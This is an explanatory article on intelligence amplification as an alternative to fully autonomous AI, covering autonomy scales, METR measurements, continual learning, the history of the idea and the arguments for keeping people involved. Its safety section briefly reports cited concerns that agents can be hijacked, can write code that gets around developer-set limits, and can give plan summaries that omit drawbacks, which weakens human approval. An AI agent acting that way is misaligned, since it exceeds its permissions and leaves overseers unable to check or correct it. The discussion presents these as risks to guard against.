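# Intelligence Amplification as an Alternative to Full Autonomy: AI Systems That Learn Alongside Their Users

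## What intelligence amplification means, and what it is an alternative to

Intelligence amplification (IA), also commonly called "augmentation," is the use of machines to increase a person's own capacity to understand, choose and act. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote of amplifying intelligence in 1956, and the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart made it a research aim in the early 1960s. Writers usually contrast it with the aim of building machines that do the work without the person. The two aims differ by degree, and machines that keep learning during use complicate the contrast further.

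### One brief, prepared three ways

Suppose a lawyer is preparing a brief for an appeal with a fixed tool, such as a legal database whose rule for ranking cases doesn't change as she works. She decides which issues will decide the appeal, reads the cases and writes the argument. If the search keeps putting overruled cases near the top, she learns to skip them, but the database continues to rank them the same way.

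She might instead work with an assistant that drafts passages and learns from her corrections. After she strikes out a citation to a decision that does not bind this court, later drafts contain fewer such citations. By the third week, she no longer has to ask for drafts that open with the strongest argument, though she still picks that argument herself.

Or she might hand the case file and the deadline to an agent that identifies the issues, searches the case law, chooses a line of argument, writes the brief and files it.

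The database and the learning assistant both amplify the lawyer. The agent working alone is an example of full autonomy, in which a machine carries out a whole task, including its intermediate decisions, without a person taking part. Its brief may be as good as hers or better. But she has not worked through the cases, so if a judge asks at the hearing why she relied on one precedent rather than another, she has to reconstruct an answer.

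Work with the learning assistant can also grow into human-machine symbiosis, a close partnership in which person and machine each supply what the other lacks and adjust to each other. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) reserves "augmentation" for tools under human control and "symbiosis" for partnerships in which both sides adapt, and complains that the literature confuses the two terms. Symbiosis is one way to achieve amplification in the broader sense. Tong's distinction matters in practice because a team that thinks it is building a tool will put the user's control first, while a team that thinks it is building a partner may give the machine more initiative.

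### Degrees of autonomy

Many designs fall between the database and the lone agent. Engineers have graded them for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For today's AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without user involvement. They define five levels and name each after the role left to the user.

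| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or makes a suggestion and waits | Plan and run the whole job |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans with the user and works on some parts independently | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work over long stretches | Give preferences and expertise, ask for changes, pause the work |
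| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a specified risk | Remove the obstacle, approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, decides and acts throughout | Monitor |

The lawyer's learning assistant belongs at level 1 or 2, and the agent that files the brief belongs at level 5. The role names can mislead because they describe the user's role, while another well-known scale, by Morris and colleagues, names its levels after the machine's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two. An "AI as consultant" takes part only when a person calls on it, whereas a "user as consultant" has already let the agent take the lead.

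Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. The scale also leaves out whether the machine learns, which is a separate question from who decides. A level 5 agent can learn nothing from use, and a level 1 assistant can change with every correction.

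Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use "fully autonomous" more narrowly, for systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. Their scale ranks systems by how much they control the program. At the level below the top, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. An agent that researched, wrote and filed the brief without the lawyer, using a fixed set of tools, would still be on that lower level. Anyone who argues against full autonomy therefore has to say which kind they mean, because a ban on one would still allow much of the other.

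The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. As Tong recounts, he places the two on separate axes and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, handles light sensing and image stabilisation automatically while the photographer still controls the picture. This view is compatible with the five levels, which measure how involved the user is rather than how much the machine does. Because automation and human control can both be high, amplification and autonomy are not clean opposites. Even an assistant that suggests an unrequested precedent acts with some independence, since it selects without being asked what to bring to the lawyer's attention. Some researchers hold that a machine partner needs more of this independence to amplify anyone's intelligence.

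### How far agents had come by late 2026

The best-known measure of agents working alone is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs AI models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated it at around 110 minutes for leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which covers METR's November 2026 update to its chart, gives a doubling time of four months. The update added open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant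 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can run unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The same page compares the human benchmark to a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the page in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates of human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic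 error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Models also lag on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

The time horizon measures AI working without a person, which is its main limit as a measure of amplification. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measures people working with AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares the two models, so it does not measure the gain over working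 without AI.

### Learning while in use

Most machine-learning systems have two phases, training and use. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, on a prepared dataset. The developer then freezes the parameters and releases the model, which cannot improve any further (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024, *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*). In continual learning, also called lifelong learning, the system keeps learning while people use it. The American defence research agency DARPA funded a programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, to produce algorithms with no separate training phase.

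A language model with fixed parameters can still seem to learn. If it rereads a file of notes about the lawyer's preferences before each session, its drafts will change. A system can therefore store what it learns in use either in the model's parameters or in a separate file, and the two methods have different weaknesses.

Either way, the system needs a learning signal to indicate how its behaviour should change. The lawyer's rewritten sentence is informative because it contains the better answer. Her acceptance or deletion of a passage is less informative but takes her no extra effort. The system can also ask for feedback through active learning, which Tong counts among the main methods of adapting to a user. The model selects examples for a person to label, so that the expert's time goes to the hardest or most ambiguous ones. Some signals need no human judgment. For example, a system that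 predicts what will happen next can compare its prediction with what did happen.

Signals from ordinary use are ambiguous. The lawyer may delete a citation because the case is irrelevant, because another case makes the same point, or because the brief is over its page limit. If the assistant takes every deletion to mean that the case is irrelevant, it will be wrong about the cases she cut for other reasons.

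The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Suppose the assistant spends the spring on appeal briefs and the autumn on commercial leases, using the same parameters for both. Each autumn update changes those parameters to reduce errors on leases, without accounting for the damage to briefs. Conventional training avoids this by having all the examples available from the start and drawing on them in random order, but an assistant that learns from a person's work gets its examples in the order the work arrives.

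Soltoggio and colleagues name three families of remedy. Replay methods store old examples, or generate imitations of them, and mix them into the new training. Parameter isolation gives different tasks different parts of the model. Regularisation discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier work, typically by having the algorithm minimise

error on new work + λ Σ bᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a parameter's present value, θᵢ* its value after the earlier work, and bᵢ an estimate of its importance to that work. The number λ sets the price of change. If it is too low the system forgets, and if it is too high the system can hardly learn. All of these methods cost extra memory or computation, and the cost may fall on the user's own device, where learning has to run alongside the work itself. Nor is all forgetting a fault. When a higher court overrules a precedent, the lawyer wants the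 assistant to stop relying on it.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the research on machines that learn alongside people uses the terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The learner is called the agent, which here means anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, so even a level 1 assistant is an agent. At each step the agent receives information about the state, or current situation (the draft so far, the court, the lawyer's latest edits). It takes an action, such as proposing a citation, and then receives a single number as a reward, perhaps 1 if the lawyer keeps the citation and −1 if she deletes it.

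Reward concerns the moment, and value concerns what follows. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, given its way of choosing actions, with later rewards counting for less:

value = expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps ahead adds 0.81. An agent that considered only the next reward would propose whatever the lawyer accepts most readily. An agent that estimates value can prefer a citation that the lawyer objects to now but that avoids a rewrite later, if the rewards reflect that benefit.

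In temporal-difference learning, the agent corrects each estimate of value using the next one, so it can learn before the brief is finished. Suppose it values the present state at 0.5, receives no reward, and arrives in a state that it values at 0.8. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later estimate implies that the earlier one should have been 0.72. The gap is 0.22, and an agent that corrects a tenth of each gap raises its first estimate to 0.522. Because the agent can make this correction at every step, the method suits systems that learn while people use them. The method can also predict signals other than reward, and the learned prediction is then called a general value function.

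### A partner that changes

The lawyer who uses a fixed database can learn its faults once, but what she knows about a learning assistant goes out of date. A system that updates many times a second may behave differently within minutes, while one that learns from a few corrections a day may take weeks to change. If she has found that the assistant misquotes cases, she checks every quotation and goes on checking after the fault has gone. It is more dangerous when she stops checking a skill that has become reliable and later learning makes it worse.

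Feng and colleagues observe that users who know an agent's strengths and weaknesses can decide which tasks to keep for themselves, but that learning to delegate well may be hard because users are uncertain at first. When the agent keeps learning, some of that uncertainty returns each time the agent changes.

The assistant learns from the lawyer's corrections, but these are hard to interpret because she is changing too. She phrases requests in ways that have worked before, stops correcting small errors she has come to expect, and may adopt the assistant's turns of phrase. If she makes fewer corrections, the drafts may have improved, or she may have lowered her standards. Tong calls this two-sided process co-adaptation, and says that good teamwork depends on it producing a shared understanding of the task, the system, each party's skills and who does what.

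Developers normally test a model between training and release, but a system that learns in use needs testing during use. Soltoggio and colleagues list measures of how much such a system forgets and how far learning one task helps it with others, including tasks it learned earlier. Those measures cover only the machine. If a lawyer's briefs get better over six months of working with an assistant, the assistant or the lawyer may have learned, and finding out which requires testing each without the other.

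## How intelligence amplification was framed from the 1940s to the 1990s

The people who first proposed intelligence amplification had no machines that learned from their users, and some had no machine that one person could sit down and use. They could still work out in advance which parts of thinking a machine might do and which would stay with the person, and their answers differed more than the shared label suggests.

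Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American scientific research during the Second World War, offered one of the earliest framings of intelligence amplification. In *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945), he imagined the memex, a mechanised store in which a person would keep "all his books, records, and communications" and consult them at great speed. The machine would retrieve documents for the person to read and link to one another.

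### Ashby's selection amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out to show that people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve social and economic problems beyond any human intellect. He argued that looking for a genius would not help, because intelligence tests find few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. He compared this limit to that of physical strength in Roman times. The Romans could have bred stronger slaves, but the real advance came with James Watt's steam engine, which drew on power from outside the human body. Ashby estimated that a modern workman could use ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

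Ashby treated problem-solving as selecting a right answer from all the possible ones, so an intelligence amplifier would amplify selection. Producing possible answers is easy. A child who doodles mathematical symbols for long enough will write a true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. With some mathematical experience, the child stops writing the false ones, and so becomes less productive and more selective.

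Selection can be measured in bits. Choosing one option from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of times the options must be halved to leave one. Suppose 1,024 cases might support a point in the lawyer's brief. Picking the best takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If her assistant narrows the cases to 8, it cuts the options by a factor of 128, or 2⁷, which supplies 7 bits. She supplies the other 3 when she picks one of the 8.

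In Ashby's own design, a person first makes a small choice, which sets off a larger one. He compared this to a stoker, who can keep a whole factory running just by lifting coal into a furnace, because the burning coal supplies the rest of the energy. Similarly, a gardener who picks a sieve has chosen what will separate the stones from the soil. In Ashby's numerical example, he needs a plumber, knows of two, and decides on Green, a choice of 1 bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits.

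Ashby acknowledged that an amplifier only looks like one to its user, because the extra selection has to come from somewhere. Suppose a water bath needs 100 temperature corrections a day, or 36,500 a year, each a 1-bit choice between warmer and cooler. If its owner uses 1,000 bits of selection to design a thermostat, each of those bits yields about 36 bits of correction over the year. The thermostat gets the rest of its information by sensing the water's temperature directly, without going through the owner.

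For harder problems, Ashby proposed a machine that would search by trial and error. Its builder connects it to the system that needs changing and designs it so that it can come to rest only when the desired condition holds. Until then, it keeps making random changes to the system. Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the homeostat. It had four interacting boxes of components that acted on four needles. If a bystander altered the connections, the homeostat tried settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until every needle was stable at the centre. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed.

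Ashby spent about half of his paper on the objection that a random search may never end. Suppose a solution has n parts and each part can take k values. A machine that can only test whole solutions may have to try kⁿ of them, but one that can settle each part separately needs only k × n tests. With a thousand parts and a hundred values for each, testing whole solutions could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ tests, which no computer could complete. Settling each part separately would take 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one test per second. Ashby expected real economies to be closer to the second case, because their parts often affect one another only some of the time. His case for practical use rests on this expectation, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question properly.

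Ashby's amplifier is closer to full autonomy than to the lawyer's assistant, because the person states a goal and the machine makes all the decisions needed to reach it. His example of a goal was a form of social organisation that would be stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. Those conditions don't rule out a police state, so a user who contributes only a few bits of information at the start has to include everything that matters in them.

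### Licklider's partnership

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reports that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, and no two of the experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. Converting their results to a common form took him several hours, after which he saw what he needed to know in seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved.

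Licklider was the only subject, and he called the sampling inadequate. He also gave up on detailed records once he saw that keeping them was the main thing he did. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence about how other researchers spend their time, but it clearly shows which work he hoped to hand over.

He then listed what each partner would do. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses and decide how to judge the answers. They would remember, for example, that somebody had done relevant work around 1947 and have an idea of which journals to search. They would also handle very unlikely events, which matter because there are so many kinds of them, and fill in when the program had no routine to apply. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. It would also make simple evaluations of proposed actions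 when there was enough basis for statistical analysis, and play a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern-matching.

Licklider qualified this division. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected human and computer contributions often to blend so thoroughly that they would be hard to separate. For example, if a man and a computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests the course the man already favoured, it is hard to say who made the decision.

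Licklider placed symbiosis between two arrangements he thought inferior. In the first, which he called the "mechanically extended man", a phrase from the engineer J. D. North, the person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. The opposite arrangement was already appearing in large military and industrial control systems. Their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, so human operators did what could not feasibly be automated and were there "more to help than to be helped". Adding a person to an automatic system does not by itself amplify that person's intelligence. The approver in Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, who waits for the agent to get stuck, may be in much the same position as Licklider's operators.

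In 1960 the main obstacle was how slowly people and computers exchanged information. Licklider described a commander who tries to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over by the time he receives the result, a 20-foot sheet of paper that suggests a tactic to investigate further. Licklider wanted a person and a computer to work on a problem at the same time, drawing and writing on a shared display. He also wanted people to be able to tell a computer what they wanted to achieve, as they do with one another, instead of specifying the steps as programmers did.

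A computer fast enough for such exchanges was too expensive for one person, so many users had to share its time. Licklider gained the money to pursue this in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency founded its Information Processing Techniques Office with him as first director. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes how he made time-sharing a priority. His idea of a network of "thinking centers" also helped lead to the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

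Licklider did not think the partnership between people and computers would last for ever. He conceded "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone, and described symbiosis as a fairly long interim. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. That left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. On this view, the case for amplification is that people and machines together will for a time outperform either alone. If machines come to perform as well without people, anyone who still prefers amplification will need a different argument for it.

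### Engelbart's trained user

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought that earlier proposals paid too little attention to the human side. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) analysed a person and the tools, concepts and methods they use as a single system. He called this system H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology, in which he is trained. Language includes both the concepts people use to divide up the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Methodology covers the procedures people use to organise their work, and training enables them to use the other three.

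The parts depend on one another, so a change to one can help little until the others change too. Engelbart illustrated this with an imaginary writing machine that would let its owner copy and rearrange passages from earlier drafts. At first it only saves retyping. But when a new draft takes almost no effort, a writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them out afterwards. The gain comes from this new way of composing, which the writer has to learn.

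He also described an architect at a large display, designing a building for a steep hillside. The computer acts as a "clerk" and does not propose a design itself. When the architect points to two places on the site, it shows the distance and height difference between them. When he enters the details of an excavation, it redraws the slope.

Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term because he had no plan to increase anyone's innate intelligence. He came to accept it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of person, tools and habits. Ashby had looked for extra selection outside the person, while Engelbart looked for it in a better organisation of abilities the person already had. If the intelligence belongs to the system, amplification is hard to measure, because testing the person without the tools does not measure the system's intelligence, and testing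 with the tools cannot show what the person has learned.

His research plan relied on bootstrapping, in which the team would build tools for its own work and then use them to build better tools. The team would be the first to test the method, so the people who suffered from a bad design could fix it. But these first users were experts with good reason to put up with long training, and what suited them might not suit anyone else.

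The result was NLS, short for "oN-Line System", which Engelbart presented in San Francisco in December 1968. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* records that the live public demonstration lasted 90 minutes. Engelbart edited text on a screen, rearranged it as an outline, followed links between passages, and worked on a shared document with colleagues miles away who appeared on the screen by video. He pointed with a mouse in one hand and typed commands with the other on a keyset, a small device with five keys that the user presses in combinations. The mouse spread to almost every office in the world but the keyset did not, most likely because a newcomer can use a mouse within minutes but has to memorise the keyset's combinations.

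### Vinge's second route to superhuman intelligence

At a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that its arrival would end the human era. He saw intelligence amplification as another route to this outcome besides the AI project most people imagined, and probably a much easier one. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so extending that mind ought to be easier than fully understanding it and building a machine to match. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

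His practical proposals were modest by comparison. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, hoping that a team would beat either a person or a computer alone. He complained that decision-support software was too much like an oracle, and wanted users to guide the program as much as it informed them. He saw artificial limbs connected to the nerves as a near-term step towards direct communication between brain and machine, and thought even a link of 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus.

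Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplification was the safer route, but found that he could not. Amplifying a few individuals would create what one of his reviewers called a sinister elite. Humans are also the product of millions of years of deadly competition, and a mind designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one. This objection challenges the assumption that giving people more power to think and act is good whoever they are, which Bush, Licklider and Engelbart had little reason to examine. Vinge did not treat amplification and AI as rivals, and he opposed any cut to AI research because he expected each field to supply the other with methods.

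### Control or delegation: the 1997 debate

By the late 1990s, millions of people used computers every day, and the argument had moved to ordinary software. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated twice in early 1997 over whether users should control programs directly or let programs act on their behalf. They published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

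Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces that let the user point at objects, make small reversible changes and see the effect within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. When the user moved the length slider, films that were too long disappeared at once.

A more persuasive example came from records of juvenile offenders in Maryland. Officials were supposed to decide on each young person's treatment within 25 days. When the software plotted 4,700 cases by age and waiting time, the plot showed that far more decisions were late than the department had expected. It also contained odd yellow lines, which the researchers took for a bug. Clicking on them brought up young people from one county, all charged with possessing narcotics and brought in on the same day, after a set of drug raids. Shneiderman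 doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a plot.

He was more deeply concerned about responsibility. People can answer for the result when they understand what a program will do and feel in control of it, but he thought talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the computer. The ACM, the computing society behind the second debate, summed up this side's case in a press release by saying that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment (ACM, 1997).

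Maes answered that people had too much to keep track of. Twenty years earlier, a computer held only the files its owner had put there. By 1997 it gave access to the World Wide Web, which changed constantly and had no overall structure to display, and many of its users had no training. She argued that overloaded people delegate in other parts of life, and proposed software agents, programs that would run for long periods, learn a user's interests, follow those interests as they changed, and take the initiative. One of her group's agents, Letizia, tracked a person's web browsing, picked out recurring keywords, and searched the links on the current page for pages likely to interest them. Another, Kasbah, bought and sold on its owner's behalf. Someone selling a second-hand CD could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and wait most of two months before lowering the price.

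Some critics said that agents would make their users stupid, and Maes partly agreed. She said that if a mechanic always repairs her car, she will never learn about cars, but she would rather learn about something else. That is a good answer when the owner can do without the skill and a mechanic is always available, but it is weaker for a lawyer who must answer a judge's questions about cases that only her agent has read.

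Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate implies. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and suggested a FilmFinder in which an agent would highlight films the user might like. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", saying that software could adapt beneath the surface as long as users could still predict what it would do. He compared this to a car engine, which adjusts itself to the temperature while the pedal still does what the driver expects. He also favoured automation that makes users more productive, as long as it leaves them in control and responsible.

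Much of the remaining disagreement arose because the two had different cases in mind. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while Maes's were untrained people on the web. Maes said she had chosen tasks in which errors would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that was always right. When a questioner raised medical systems and cockpits, Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

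Shneiderman gave an example from his second debate with Maes. He had lent his autofocus camera to a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, who did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. It focused on the poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were useless. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, Wexelblat and perhaps the manufacturer. In his closing statement he pleaded for studies of real users doing real tasks, but neither he nor Maes presented a study comparing the two approaches.

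### Which side did the learning

In most of these designs, the person did the adapting. Licklider expected that a user would quickly learn to print letters that the computer could read. The T in Engelbart's H-LAM/T stands for the training of the human. NLS improved when his programmers rewrote it, and it did none of the high-level thinking. It could store, rearrange and display an argument, but the person had to compose it and notice if it was bad. Ashby's homeostat changed its own settings in response to its needles, but it built up no knowledge of the person who had disturbed it.

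Maes's agents, by contrast, made small judgments of their own, about which page was worth reading or when to lower a price. They also drew conclusions about a particular person from that person's behaviour, and Maes's group had also built agents that learned to handle email this way. Later researchers took this much further. The last step of the Alberta Plan, a 2020s research programme, is intelligence amplification by a partner that learns continually.

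One of Maes's design principles was to let users see the agent's model of them, as a remedy for cases where the agent misunderstood them. Shneiderman applauded this principle and said that most work on agents did not do this.

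## Arguments for augmenting people instead of replacing them, and the objections

Licklider defended partnership between people and computers because he thought it would outperform either alone, and he expected that advantage to end. Recent writers have looked for other reasons to keep people involved, including workers' knowledge, safety, political power and the way tools fail. The arguments about workers' knowledge and tool failure still depend on what machines can't yet do, so they weaken as machines improve.

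### Knowledge that stays with the people who do the work

Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the July 2026 manifesto of an American AI lab, argues roughly as follows:

1. Much of the knowledge that makes work productive is tacit (people can use it without being able to state it), local to one workplace and constantly changing.
2. A central model that its developer trains once and then freezes cannot hold knowledge of that kind.
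3. The people who do the work hold this knowledge and keep producing more of it.
4. Therefore AI should be spread among those people and work with them, instead of replacing them.

The lab takes the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. It takes the rest of its case from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planning fails because no planner can gather the knowledge scattered across an economy. For example, a chef working on a recipe relies on know-how that outsiders can't easily discern, and the restaurant next door may need different know-how. The lab's industrial example is Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on its automated lines so that its workers would keep the skill to teach the machines.

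Thinking Machines concedes that autonomous AI works well in chess and mathematics. The strongest chess engines learn purely by playing against themselves, and frontier models now solve long-standing mathematical problems on their own. In both fields the goal is fixed and easy to express, and there is no hidden knowledge.

But both features come in degrees, so the exception extends well beyond those two fields. In software, an automated test can express the goal, and the code contains much of what a programmer needs to know, though often not why the customer wanted the feature. Legal research resembles chess in that the precedents are public, but no database records what a particular client would accept in a settlement. Engineers can also extend the exception by inventing automatic ways to grade more tasks. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect vague tasks that depend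 on context to hold out longest, because examples are hard to collect and success is hard to grade. That makes these tasks expensive to automate, but the manifesto's argument requires a stronger barrier than expense. The barrier still existed in late 2026, when models could not yet design AI evaluations that METR found useful.

The most serious objection is that recorded work may make tacit knowledge learnable. A lawyer may be unable to explain why she strikes out certain citations, but an AI system could learn to do the same from 2,000 of her deletions. *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents an economic model in which AI makes it possible to transfer local knowledge that was once inseparable from its holder, and lets one decision-maker process more information. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, restates the result for a company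 with a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs". Once headquarters has the local knowledge, it no longer needs to leave decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, though they also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation.

In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes a partial answer from Hayek, who said that the knowledge he meant "cannot enter into statistics". This implies that even an all-powerful language model could not handle it. However, a model trained on individual records can keep many of the circumstances that statistics lose by adding cases together. Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep information dispersed when the companies leading AI development are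 in the business of centralising it.

The objection weakens the claim about tacit knowledge more than the claim about change. Old records don't show what diners will like next year, and if the chef leaves, nobody adds new ones. A machine could generate its own experience, as chess engines do, but only where it can tell good results from bad, and in a restaurant it would need diners to judge the food.

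Keeping knowledge local also does not guarantee that people stay employed. Thinking Machines sells tools for training models on a customer's own knowledge, and acknowledges that it benefits when customers make the most of what sets them apart. If the product works, a model can absorb at least some of that knowledge. A restaurant could train a model on its chef's choices, own the model, and then dismiss the chef. The argument from knowledge therefore supports having many separately owned models better than it supports keeping people in the work. Who owns the learning assistant matters too, because the assistant that adapts best to the lawyer is also the best record of how she works.

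### Safety and the control people give up

Mitchell and colleagues argue against fully autonomous agents in their narrow sense of the term, agents that write and run their own code. Their case comes down to this:

1. Agents built on language models make mistakes, and outsiders can hijack them.
2. The more control a person hands over, the further a mistake can spread before anyone stops it.
3. An agent that writes and runs its own code can get around limits that its developers set.
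4. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. Therefore nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

Unsupervised work gets riskier as it gets longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake. A person who catches and corrects half of the errors raises that chance to 61%.

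Mitchell and colleagues assessed risk differently. They collected descriptions of agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, identified 14 values at stake, and reasoned about how greater autonomy would affect each one. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy. They also say that some benefits rise, including efficiency and the range of help an agent can give, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit.

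Their reasoning is most convincing on security. As long as developers decide what code an agent can use, they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. But an agent that writes new code may create a way to contact them that nobody foresaw.

They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computer systems reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people averted disaster only by comparing different warning systems and recognising the error.

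People usually keep control of a machine by approving what it proposes, but that may add little protection. The essayist Gwern Branwen, writing about AI that only gives advice, points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people check a system less as they come to trust it. A machine's summary of its plan may also leave out the drawback that would have made a person refuse. The researcher Ben Green, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), studied policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can, and that this lets agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid the blame. In the 100-step example, an approver who catches only one error in twenty raises the chance of a flawless job from 37% to 38%.

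The people who caught the false alarm in 1980 had a second source of information, but a lawyer who relies on the agent's own summary to approve a brief does not. She would be a better safeguard if she had read the main cases herself. A rule that keeps the agent out of the court's filing system would also be a better safeguard, because it works even when she isn't paying attention.

The safety argument is therefore a good reason to restrict what agents can do and to give overseers independent information. But an employer could satisfy Mitchell and colleagues and still replace most of the lawyer's work with an agent limited to a fixed set of tools.

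### Power and the need for people's work

Drago and Laine start from the reasons that powerful institutions have for treating ordinary people well:

1. States and companies invest in people because their work brings in taxes and profits, and because people can vote their rulers out or threaten revolt.
2. AI that does all the work more cheaply would remove the economic reason and could weaken the political one.
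3. Over the long run, institutions tend to follow their incentives.
4. Therefore people should remain economically necessary for as long as possible, which means building AI that augments them.

Drago and Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little from educating its citizens, and they expect the same of governments that live on taxes from AI companies. They also answer the common objection that some jobs, such as teaching, will always go to humans. Parents may well want human teachers, they argue, but a state that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

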